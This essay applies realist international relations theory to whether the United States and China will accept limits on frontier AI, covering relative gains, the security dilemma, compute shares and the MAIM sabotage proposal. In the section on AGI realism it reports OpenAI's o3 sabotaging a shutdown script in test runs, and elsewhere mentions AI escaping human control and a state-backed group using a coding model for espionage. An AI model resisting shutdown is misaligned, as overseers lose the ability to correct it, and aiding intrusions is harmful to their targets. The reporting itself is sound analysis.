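# Realist International Relations Theory and Cooperation on Frontier AI

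## What realism claims and what counts as a safety constraint

Realism is a school of thought in international relations that explains what states do by the distribution of power among them and the absence of any government above them. Realists usually contrast their view with liberalism, which older writers call idealism and which puts more weight on shared norms, trade and cooperation. The realist tradition goes back to the Greek historian Thucydides and has revived this century as tension between the great powers has grown.

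The United States and China compete to build the most capable AI systems, and both governments have said that such systems could be dangerous. Realists disagree about whether rivals in that position will accept limits on their own AI for the sake of safety. Some argue from the balance of power that states try to stop any rival from becoming dominant, by building their own strength or by allying, and so refuse limits that might let a rival pull ahead. Others start from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond, and think restraint is possible under the right conditions. Hegemonic stability theorists expect open, rule-based cooperation when there is a hegemon, a state strong enough to make and enforce the rules and bear most of the burden of maintaining them. They expect that cooperation to decay when the hegemon declines.

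### The premises realists share

Textbook lists of realist premises vary a little. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give "the three S's (and one z)": statism, survival, self-help and a zero-sum view of politics, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Political Realism in International Relations*, W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds egoism and a general scepticism about the place of ethics in relations among states. Four premises matter most for arguments about cooperation.

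Realism starts from anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority can protect states or enforce their agreements, not that there is disorder. Unlike a firm whose supplier breaks a contract, a government whose treaty partner cheats has no court that can compel the partner to comply. It can retaliate, withdraw or put up with the cheating.

Self-help follows from anarchy because no state can rely on others to rescue it. Each state is therefore responsible for its own survival, and realists conclude that power decides most of what happens between states. In Thucydides' classic statement of this view, Athenian envoys tell the people of Melos, a small island that Athens was about to destroy, that independent states survive only when they are powerful.

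Realists also point to uncertainty about intentions. A government can count a rival's missiles or data centres, but it cannot know who will lead the rival in ten years or what those leaders will want. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that among people without a government, suspicion can lead each side to strike first for its own safety, even when neither bears the other any malice. Realists apply the same argument to states.

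In realist theory, survival is a state's first aim because it can pursue no other aim without it. Open University course material concludes that "meaningful or sustainable cooperation is unlikely", but many realists would reject this strong version of the theory. Realist premises allow a state to restrain itself. A government that believes its own AI could get out of control has a survival reason for caution, and twentieth-century classical realists such as Hans Morgenthau valued that kind of prudence. But the premises do imply that the government will ask what its rival is doing in the meantime. Realists call this attention to relative gains, meaning what a state gets from a deal compared with what its rival gets.

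Thucydides also supplied the argument about shifts in power that commentators now apply most often to the United States and China. He thought the real cause of the war between Athens and Sparta was the growth of Athenian power and the fear it produced in Sparta, and he treated the incidents just before the war as secondary. The American political scientist Graham Allison popularised the phrase "Thucydides trap" for the danger when a rising power rivals an established one. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of neorealism, explained competition between states by anarchy instead of human nature. He argued that states with no common authority above them will compete, however well-meaning they are.

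The branches of realism disagree about what follows. Offensive realists hold that because no state can be sure of others' intentions, a state is safest if it gains as much power as possible and dominates if it can. Defensive realists hold that a bid for dominance usually drives other states to combine against it, so a state does better with only as much power as it needs to be safe. Hegemonic stability theorists, unlike both, treat one state's dominance as a source of order.

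### Frontier AI and the two states that lead it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American company OpenAI, describes systems that can do broad and complex mental work, including planning, reasoning and coordinating, and distinguishes them from narrow tools such as image recognition. Because the definition moves with the technology, a treaty that named a fixed level of capability would soon cover ordinary models.

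Realists have reason to care because such systems could change many parts of national power at once. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Nuclear-armed submarines deter attack only because they are hard to find, and the United States would then be deploying new ones into an ocean far more transparent than their designers had planned for. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and Pruet and colleagues list as unsettled whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power at all.

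The two rivals are the United States and China. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". He counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to depend less on either leader by holding part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent. Segal doubts that this will be enough if costs keep climbing.

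The United States and China both depend on private firms, but the state's authority over them differs. Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest drivers of AI innovation, and notes that American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while Washington spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He also thinks the United States has not settled whether firms or the state should govern AI, whereas the Communist Party is plainly in command in China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

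Compute is the easiest part of AI power to count. It is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the world total at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months.

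Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records help track where they end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses those records and data on domestic production to estimate that the United States has acquired 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese-language news story *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but it relies more on weaker models. Its own industry is not about to close the gap, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

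Smuggling makes these shares uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China had. Chinese firms also rent capacity in data centres abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, counts all the compute available to Chinese firms and still projects an American lead of six or seven times in 2027. In its projection, much stricter enforcement of American export controls, which forbid selling a technology to certain countries or buyers without a government licence, would raise the lead to twelve times. By 2030 Rhodium Group's scenarios run from three times to seventeen, depending on American policy and on how fast China's chip production grows.

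The two states are much closer on the models themselves. Analysts usually measure the gap by how many months earlier an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets similar results. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model of spring 2026, about eight months behind, while its maker claimed three to six. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a Chinese model of June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat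 as models may fall behind* (2026) raised the prospect of a gap of up to nine months.

Chinese officials can point to a very different number. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) supports this, citing 2.7% from Stanford's survey, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, even though American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion against China's $12.4 billion.

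The size of the gap depends on the test. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 answered 98.6% of the questions on one set of school math competition problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered all of them. On a private test in which a model has to rebuild software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the checks and GPT-5.5 passed 78%. Leading models get similar scores on easy tests, and public tests can leak into training data. The estimates in months deserve more trust because they draw on many tests, including hard ones, and six to eight months is a fair reading of the gap at the end of 2026.

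Nobody knows how much such a lead is worth. According to Rhodium Group, the American debate centers on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. A lead of a few months could be decisive if that process becomes fully automatic and very fast, but if its effects come gradually, the follower can stay close behind.

### Five steps of constraint

A safety constraint here is a limit that a state accepts on its own AI. Export controls do not count, however much they slow the target down, because one state places them on another, often in the name of security. Promises by companies count only where a government adopts or enforces them. Constraints fall on a five-step scale, ordered by how much capability a state gives up.

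1. Declared principles. A government puts its name to a text about how AI ought to develop, for instance that it should stay under human control. Its laboratories can carry on exactly as before.
2. Exchange of information and notice of incidents. Governments tell each other about risks they have found, or give warning when a system fails badly. The cost is small but real, since a warning may reveal a weakness, or a capability that the rival had not suspected.
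3. Limits on particular uses. The standard example is a promise that humans, and never an AI system, will take the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The state gives up one application and keeps the model along with all its other applications.
4. Testing open to others. Foreign or international testers examine a state's models. They may learn what the models can do, where they break and something of how the developers built them, and they can contradict the government's own account in public.
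5. Limits on development. States cap the compute that goes into training, stop at an agreed level of capability or slow their schedule. Here a state gives up capability itself, and if its rival cheats it may lose the lead.

The ranking holds for typical cases, but individual agreements may not fit it. Few governments want to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so they give up almost nothing by renouncing the option, whereas a ban on using AI in cyber operations, which is also a limit on use, would be a significant sacrifice. Governments also give up far less by accepting testers from an ally than from a rival. Placing an agreement on the scale therefore requires looking at what the signatories had to stop doing, as well as at the wording.

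It also matters who else is bound. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that in cybersecurity the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scores about the same as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. As an example of what that level already allows, Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a successor to the Chinese model that CAISI assessed, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox web browser in an offline test, for about $1,000 each and without human input. If the leading state alone stops at some dangerous level, others may well reach it within the year. This is why proposals at the top of the scale often demand that the rival slow down too. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many American hawks argue that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, the United States can risk slowing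 down only if China does so in parallel.

### How to test the theories

Critics have long complained that realists can explain any outcome after the fact. The remedy is for proponents of each theory to say in advance which states will accept a constraint, up to which step and under what conditions, and what would count against their theory.

Most agreements that make headlines don't help distinguish between realist theories. A declaration that requires no sacrifice, such as a joint statement that AI should be safe, is consistent with every theory, so it isn't evidence for one over another. A balance-of-power realist expects states to sign because refusing looks bad. A security-dilemma theorist sees an easy first signal of goodwill, and a hegemonic stability theorist sees either the leader setting the agenda or others humouring it. Some refusals are equally uninformative. If two rivals reject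 a cap on training that neither could verify, both the balance of power and the security dilemma can explain the refusal.

Cases where the theories predict different outcomes are the most informative. If Washington and Beijing, roughly level in capability, opened their models to each other's testers, balance-of-power realists should be surprised, because each side would be exposing its strength to the state it most fears. Hegemonic stability theorists should be surprised too, because no leader would have imposed or paid for the bargain. Security-dilemma theorists could have predicted it, provided they had said beforehand that testers could tell safety work from offensive work and catch cheating in time. If the United States instead wrote testing rules, covered the cost, and saw most other states join, that would support hegemonic stability theory. Balance-of-power realists could then defend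 their view only if China stayed out and formed its own group.

Such a test is harder than it sounds, partly because the result depends on how power is measured. The United States has something like the dominance a hegemon needs in compute, but it has a near-equal on model scores, where the gap is 3%. Theorists who choose the measure after the event can always find one that fits, so they have to choose it beforehand. Compute is a better measure of long-run position because it is harder to catch up in than test scores, while the lag in months better shows how soon a rival will have the same capability.

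The other difficulty is that policy shapes the distribution of power. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 differ more than fivefold, and much of the spread comes from US policy choices. Realists treat power as the cause and policy as the effect, but when a government uses chip controls to widen its lead, the lead is partly a result of the policy it is supposed to explain. It therefore matters a great deal what the balance of compute and models was before a decision and what the government did next. There are far too few agreements for statistics, and the same leaders were behind several of them, so the result will be a judgement about how well realism fits the cases.

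### Why the record starts in 2018

In August 2018 the US Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave export controls on commercial technology with military uses a permanent legal basis and ordered the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed protection for national security. That November the Commerce Department asked for public comment on a list of candidates that included AI. The Act came in a year of open rivalry with China. In January the Pentagon had called China a strategic competitor in its new defence strategy, and by the summer the two countries were raising tariffs on each other's goods. In 2017 Beijing had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

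Realist arguments apply to states that see each other as rivals, so years before 2018 would add little. Starting later, say with the American chip controls of October 2022 or the release of ChatGPT a few weeks afterwards, would leave out the period when the rivalry took shape, before most governments had thought much about the safety of advanced AI. But general-purpose models were weak in 2018 and few officials regarded them as a danger, so the lack of agreements that required sacrifices in the first four years or so is little evidence of whether rivals can reach them.

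## Balance of power and the refusal of binding limits

Balance-of-power realists are the most pessimistic about agreements on AI safety. They expect rivals to sign statements that commit them to nothing and to refuse any binding limit, because a state that slows down while its rival does not may never regain its position. Even a cautious government that believes advanced AI is dangerous can refuse limits because it considers falling behind a greater risk.

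### Why states balance

Waltz gave the argument its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In his account, anarchy and the wish to survive are enough to make states balance. Leaders watch their rivals, copy what works and try to close any gap that might become dangerous. Leaders who neglect this put their state at risk, and others learn from their mistakes.

Later realists built on Waltz's argument that when two insecure states could both profit from a deal, each has to ask "Who will gain more?", because the one that gains more may use the extra strength against the other. Waltz added that states dislike depending on others for anything vital. A strict AI treaty raises both worries because it divides up future power and makes each side rely on the other's good faith.

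*Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a less ambitious foreign policy, describes two ways states can balance. Internal balancing means turning a state's own wealth, technology and people into strength. External balancing means forming alliances and trying to split those of rivals. Coalitions eventually defeated every state that tried to dominate modern Europe, from the Habsburgs to Napoleon and Nazi Germany. The Cold War had only two great powers, and alliances mattered less than what each built for itself. When the Soviet Union matched the American number of nuclear weapons in the 1970s, the United States spent more on research to keep its lead in quality. If AI also has two leaders, realists should look first for internal balancing, in the form of chip factories, data centres and research budgets.

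The Chicago political scientist John Mearsheimer took the argument further. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he added two assumptions to the premises that realists share, that every great power can do others some harm and that states calculate rationally. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he set out his version of offensive realism, in which great powers keep seeking power because they cannot tell how much is enough. He argued that even nuclear-armed states that can already destroy each other keep seeking nuclear superiority.

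Waltz thought that too much power provokes resistance, but he insisted that his theory explained broad patterns, not what a particular government does in a particular year. Predicting a chip rule or a summit from the balance of power therefore requires the further assumption that leaders recognise the pressures it creates and act on them fairly quickly.

### Grieco's formula

Many liberals accepted that states are selfish and live under anarchy, but still thought that rivals could cooperate. Robert Keohane and other neoliberal institutionalists reasoned with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A political scientist's blog essay, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), gives a standard version. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5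 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 10. If they play once, both defect. Over three rounds, each loses 15 if both always defect, compared with 3 if both always cooperate.

Repetition can change the result if the players don't know when the game will end. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Defecting first improves a player's payoff by 1 in that round but worsens it by 4 in every later round. A player therefore gains nothing by defecting first as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in five. Neoliberals concluded that the main obstacle to cooperation is cheating, and that institutions can remove much of it by helping states detect cheats.

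Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had missed half the problem. Even if nobody cheats, a state may turn down a profitable deal because its partner would profit more. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they care above all about not losing ground to others. He put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from the deal, and W is its rival's gain. The number k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains, and U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. The state accepts the deal if U is above zero.

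A hypothetical safety deal gives one state a gain of 10 and its rival a gain of 14. The first state's utility, U, is its own gain minus k times the gap of 4, where k is the weight it puts on the gap. At k = 1, U is 6 and the state accepts. At k = 3, U is −2 and it refuses, although the deal would have left it better off than before. U is zero at k = 2.5, and the state refuses at any higher k. If both states gain 10, there is no gap and both accept at any k.

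| Deal | Own gain (V) | Rival's gain (W) | U at k = 1 | U at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal gains | 10 | 14 | 6 | −2 |
| Equal gains | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unequal gains, and the rival hands over 0.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Unequal gains, and the deal averts a disaster that would cost each side 20 | 30 | 34 | 26 | 18 |

The third row shows that a small payment can save a deal that would otherwise fail, because it both raises one side's gain and lowers the other's. A state with k = 1 accepts any deal that gives its rival less than twice its own gain, while a state with k = 3 refuses once its rival gains a third more than it does.

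The fourth row reflects an objection in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), which accepts realist premises but argues that Grieco ignored what happens if there is no deal. A state may resent an ally that gains far more from an alliance but still join if the alliance saves it from destruction by a common enemy. In the case of AI, the common enemy would be a system that escapes human control. Averting that disaster adds the same amount to both sides' payoffs and leaves the gap at 4, so even a state with k = 3 accepts comfortably.

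But leaders have to believe in the disaster. A leader who sees a one in twenty chance that the deal will avert it should add 1 to each side's gain instead of 20, and a state with k = 3 then still refuses, at U = −1. It accepts only if the chance exceeds one in ten. Realists who expect refusal can therefore grant that AI might be catastrophic, as long as they hold that leaders are more certain of the danger from a rival than of the danger from AI.

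The outcome then depends on k, the state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, which Grieco never measured. Lieshout gives the example of a state that stands to gain 25 while its partner gains 60. Grieco's general rule that states shun deals in which others gain more implies refusal, but with k at 0.7 the formula gives U = 0.5 and the state accepts. Grieco did say that k is larger when the partner is an old adversary, the deal concerns security, the state's own power is declining, or gains in one field convert easily into power in others. The United States and China meet most of these conditions in AI. Decline is the doubtful one, because the American share of newly acquired compute is rising, while the US lead in models is only six to eight months.

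Who gains more from a limit depends on its design. Suppose both governments agreed to train nothing more capable than today's best American model. American laboratories would have to stop at once, while Chinese ones could continue for several months until they caught up, so Washington would be giving up its lead. A freeze on compute at present shares would instead favor the United States by locking in its advantage of roughly seven to one.

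Naval negotiators faced this problem a century ago. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on a ratio of 5:5:3 for their battleship fleets. Japanese naval officers resented the lower limit, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. Balance-of-power realists point to the collapse, but an equally notable fact is that rivals kept to an unequal limit for more than a decade, on ships that were easy to count.

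### When relative gains matter

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, tried to dissolve the dispute. He modeled states that care only about their own gains and asked when they would still act as if they cared about the gap. The answer depends on how much states lose by fighting. If the losses are small enough to make force a real option, a state that gains more today can use its advantage to attack tomorrow, so its partner has good reason to refuse unequal deals. If the losses are too large, the extra gains threaten nobody and cooperation becomes possible. In Powell's terms, k, the sensitivity to the gap in gains, depends on the situation and is not a fixed feature of states.

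Duncan Snidal published a different objection the same year. He found that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. Grieco's formula can illustrate why. Suppose the state with k = 3 has two rivals that worry it equally, and only one of them is a party to the deal. Its rivals then gain 7 on average instead of 14, and the deal is worth 19 to it instead of −2. It would still accept if nine tenths of its worry were about the rival in the deal.

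Grieco was not persuaded. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), he objected that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions, and that Powell's model, though useful, left out other reasons for caring about gaps in gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that did not rely on the assumptions Grieco had criticized.

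AI comes close to Snidal's two-player case, since the United States and China are nearly alone at the frontier. If other states became serious competitors, the two would have more reason to make deals with each other.

Powell's condition is harder to judge because both states have nuclear weapons. James Fearon addresses the question in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable tasks about as well as people, would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in one blow or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation in advance, and the defender could add decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from computer networks. If Fearon is right, a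 state cannot use a lead in AI to conquer its rival, and leaders should be able to tolerate unequal gains.

A lead can still be useful without conquest. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, arms affect how the states settle their disputes as well as who would win a war. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite some signs that AI already has this effect. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90% of a spying campaign against about thirty targets, with roughly four successful break-ins. In April 2026 the company said that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and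 browser. A state well ahead in such tools can steal secrets and threaten infrastructure without either side using nuclear weapons.

In the more extreme case, a lead could end the contest altogether. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on fear of later punishment. If one round of successful cheating gave the cheat a permanent victory, the other side could never punish it, and cooperation would not be worthwhile however likely further rounds were. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

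So Powell's condition holds for espionage, cyberattacks and pressure in a crisis, but probably not for invasion, which makes k high but not unlimited. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders will act on what they think AI can do. If they fear a disarming strike, they may refuse a limit, or attack first, even when the strike is technically impossible.

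### AGI realism and its critics

The best-known academic realists writing on the balance of power built their theories without AI in mind. Mearsheimer's book came out in 2001, and Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances*, which argued that states balance against threats, not power alone, came out in 1987. For Walt, a state is more threatening when it is strong, close by, well equipped to attack and apparently hostile. Applied to AI, his theory explains why Japan and South Korea might side with the United States, which has far more compute than China but lies an ocean away. A critic on the website Russia Matters complains that American academic realists have said little about how geopolitics has merged with trade and innovation policy. People who work on AI have filled that gap.

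The most influential of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he coined the term "AGI realism" for the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that it must not "screw it up". He expected automated AI research to compress years of progress into months, so that even a short lead could become militarily decisive. He also argued that a long lead would help with safety, because a country two years ahead could slow down at the dangerous moment and then press its terms on others, while a country only two months ahead would have to race.

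Aschenbrenner's position is close to Mearsheimer's advice, but Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win because it is a democracy, a reason Mearsheimer would not give. Structural realists expect any great power to want the lead, whatever its form of government. On their view, Chinese leaders have the same reason to refuse an American lead as Americans have to seek one.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this, then a government that is losing the race has a strong reason to attack before it ends. The winner could also lose control of a system built in haste, or its democracy could decay as a few officials and executives gain enormous power.

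Mateusz, in a 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, raises the more basic doubt that an American project might produce great strength but not the decisive advantage that would justify the risk. He notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. He also cites the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have kept outsiders away with Stone Age weapons. The island is a poor comparison because nobody has much to gain from subduing it, and he concedes that other factors were involved. The three wars are better evidence, though the United States never staked its survival on any of them. China, with nuclear weapons and its own AI industry, would be much harder to coerce than any of these opponents.

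Defensive realists would expect an open American bid for AI supremacy to unite its opponents. According to Defense Priorities, pursuing global dominance also overstretches the United States and encourages its allies to spend less on their own defence.

Dodge and Hochberg go furthest in opposing agreements, rejecting any form of AI arms control with China. They argue that China is behind in models and chips, so a limit that slows everyone would help it catch up. They also argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party could quietly ignore it. As precedents they cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They recommend denying China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent for as long as the West controls them, which they estimate at five to ten years.

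Their first reason follows relative-gains logic and fits the example of a capability ceiling. Their second reason is the risk of cheating, but the history is less one-sided than they suggest, because the Soviet Union dismantled large numbers of missiles under inspection in the late 1980s. The bigger weakness is that they leave out the fourth row of the table. They report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 test runs, and in 7 of 100 even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. They call control over the spread of such technology extremely important. Yet they treat that danger as a reason for the United States to go faster, and never consider how much it would increase both sides' gains from a limit.

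### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a way for rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that a state that reached superintelligence first might dominate everyone else or lose control of the technology, and that either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival. Rivals therefore have a motive to stop the project. They also have the means, because a leading AI project needs large data centres, a lot of electricity and staff whom foreign agents can recruit. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, launch cyberattacks on power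 supplies and cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Each government knows that the other can do this, so neither tries for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the leading AI powers were already in this standoff. To keep it stable, they wanted governments to explain in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to be sure that nobody was racing to build superintelligence. They also proposed keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and strengthening the domestic chip industry.

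This is balancing by threat, which realists should find familiar, and it requires no trust. A state that holds back only because it fears sabotage has not accepted a safety constraint as the five-step scale defines it. But if it opens its data centres to inspection to avoid an attack, it has taken the fourth step, testing open to others, for a purely selfish reason. Balance-of-power realists can thus explain some deep concessions, provided the threat of sabotage is credible.

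Critics dispute MAIM's credibility. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, soon questioned the parallel with nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack, and everyone can recognise a missile launch. Under MAIM, it threatens to strike first, at a project that may look like any other data centre, and it has to judge when a rival is too close. Satellites cannot detect better algorithms. The government therefore risks starting a war with a nuclear power over a false alarm, or waiting until it is too late to stop the project.

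In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller's framework covers three ways the owner of an AI project can try to prevent such attacks. The owner can protect the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure rivals by being open or sharing technology. Protection creates another difficulty, because the obvious methods, hardening and hiding the project, would reduce the openness to rivals that MAIM needs. Secret sabotage also weakens the threat of retaliation, since a government cannot easily punish an attacker it cannot identify.

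Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons also undercuts MAIM's starting premise. If superintelligence would not let its owner disarm a nuclear rival, that rival has less reason to risk a war to prevent it. MAIM probably works best against a visible, concentrated and rapid attempt at dominance, and poorly against the steady, dispersed progress that firms are making now.

### What balance-of-power realists should predict

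The predictions below assume that leaders in Washington and Beijing have a high k, around 3, towards each other. Power is measured by compute and the gap in months between models, and steps refer to the five-step scale.

1. **Export policy of the leader.** The United States restricts the chips and tools that would help China most, and tightens the rules when China gets closer. It sells older technology if the money strengthens American firms more than the chips strengthen China. Selling chips near the best available to China for revenue, while the gap in models is narrowing, would count against the theory.

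2. **Response of the target.** China builds its own chips, stockpiles foreign ones and finds ways around the controls. It does not accept limits on its AI in exchange for supplies, because that would leave it dependent on its rival.

3. **Allies.** Each leader presses its friends to join its controls. States that feel more threatened by China accept American rules at some commercial cost, while states far from both try to buy from both.

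4. **Cheap pledges between rivals.** The two governments sign declared principles (step 1) and promise not to do things that neither wants to do (step 3), such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. The theory allows these because they leave the balance unchanged.

5. **Binding limits between rivals.** Neither government opens its best models to the other's testers (step 4) or caps its own development (step 5). When they discuss caps, the leader prefers to freeze existing shares and the follower prefers a common ceiling. A deal at either step that clearly benefits one side more, and that both keep while they could safely break it, would be the most damaging evidence against balance-of-power realism.

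6. **Equal gains.** A binding limit becomes possible if the sides are close to level, if one compensates the other, or if both governments come to see a shared disaster as likely. Realists who rely on this exception have to show that the gains looked equal, or the disaster likely, before the deal and not only after it.

7. **Limits aimed at third parties.** Washington and Beijing cooperate to keep dangerous models from terrorists and smaller states even while they race each other. The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union promoted together in the middle of their own arms race.

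8. **Summits.** Large meetings produce long lists of signatures under texts without obligations. States near the frontier strike out or refuse any wording that would bind them, and states far behind ask for binding rules, which would cost them little and restrain the leaders. If a summit text did oblige the leading states to stop at an agreed level of capability, and they complied, balance-of-power realists would have to explain it by equal gains, compensation or a shared danger, or admit that they were wrong.

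## The security dilemma and conditional restraint

Some realists accept every premise behind the balance-of-power argument but, because of the security dilemma, still expect rivals to hold back in certain circumstances. If a state's precautions provoke responses that leave it in more danger, it has a selfish reason to restrain itself, provided it can expect its rival to do the same.

### Herz, Jervis and the stag hunt

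The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), published a few months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Herz started from groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group fears attack, so it gathers power. That frightens the others into doing the same, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on", even if no group is greedy or aggressive.

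The American political scientist Robert Jervis asked why, in that case, "are we not all dead?" *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins its answer with the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts. If any one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go for the rabbit, and voicing his doubts gives the others more reason to leave too. In this game, called the stag hunt or trust dilemma, a player who is sure the others will cooperate wants to do the same, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma he would still rather cheat.

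Cooperation is harder for states than for the hunters in a stag hunt. A peaceful government cannot bind its successors, and many measures it takes to protect itself threaten others. Britain needed a navy to keep its sea lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. Governments can also overlook the option of joint restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memorandum compares the outcomes if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built, but omits the case in which neither did.

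Jervis thought that cooperation becomes more likely when joint restraint brings greater benefits, when cheating brings smaller gains, when a race on both sides does more harm, and when each side has more confidence in the other. He gave most weight to how much a state loses if its rival cheats. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait and see, while a vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, took a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, which had strong neighbours on every side, claimed a right to intervene in its neighbours' upheavals.

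### Glaser and restraint as self-help

In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, used this idea to challenge pessimistic realists. He argued that self-help requires a state to look after its own security, but not necessarily to compete. An arms race is also dangerous, because the state may lose it or frighten its rival so badly that war becomes more likely. If those risks exceed the risk that the rival cheats on an agreement, a purely selfish state should choose the agreement.

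Glaser also responded to worries about relative gains. In his view, a state needs the ability to carry out particular military tasks, such as holding its borders or retaliating after an attack. A deal that makes both sides better at defending and worse at attacking can raise the rival's security without lowering anyone else's.

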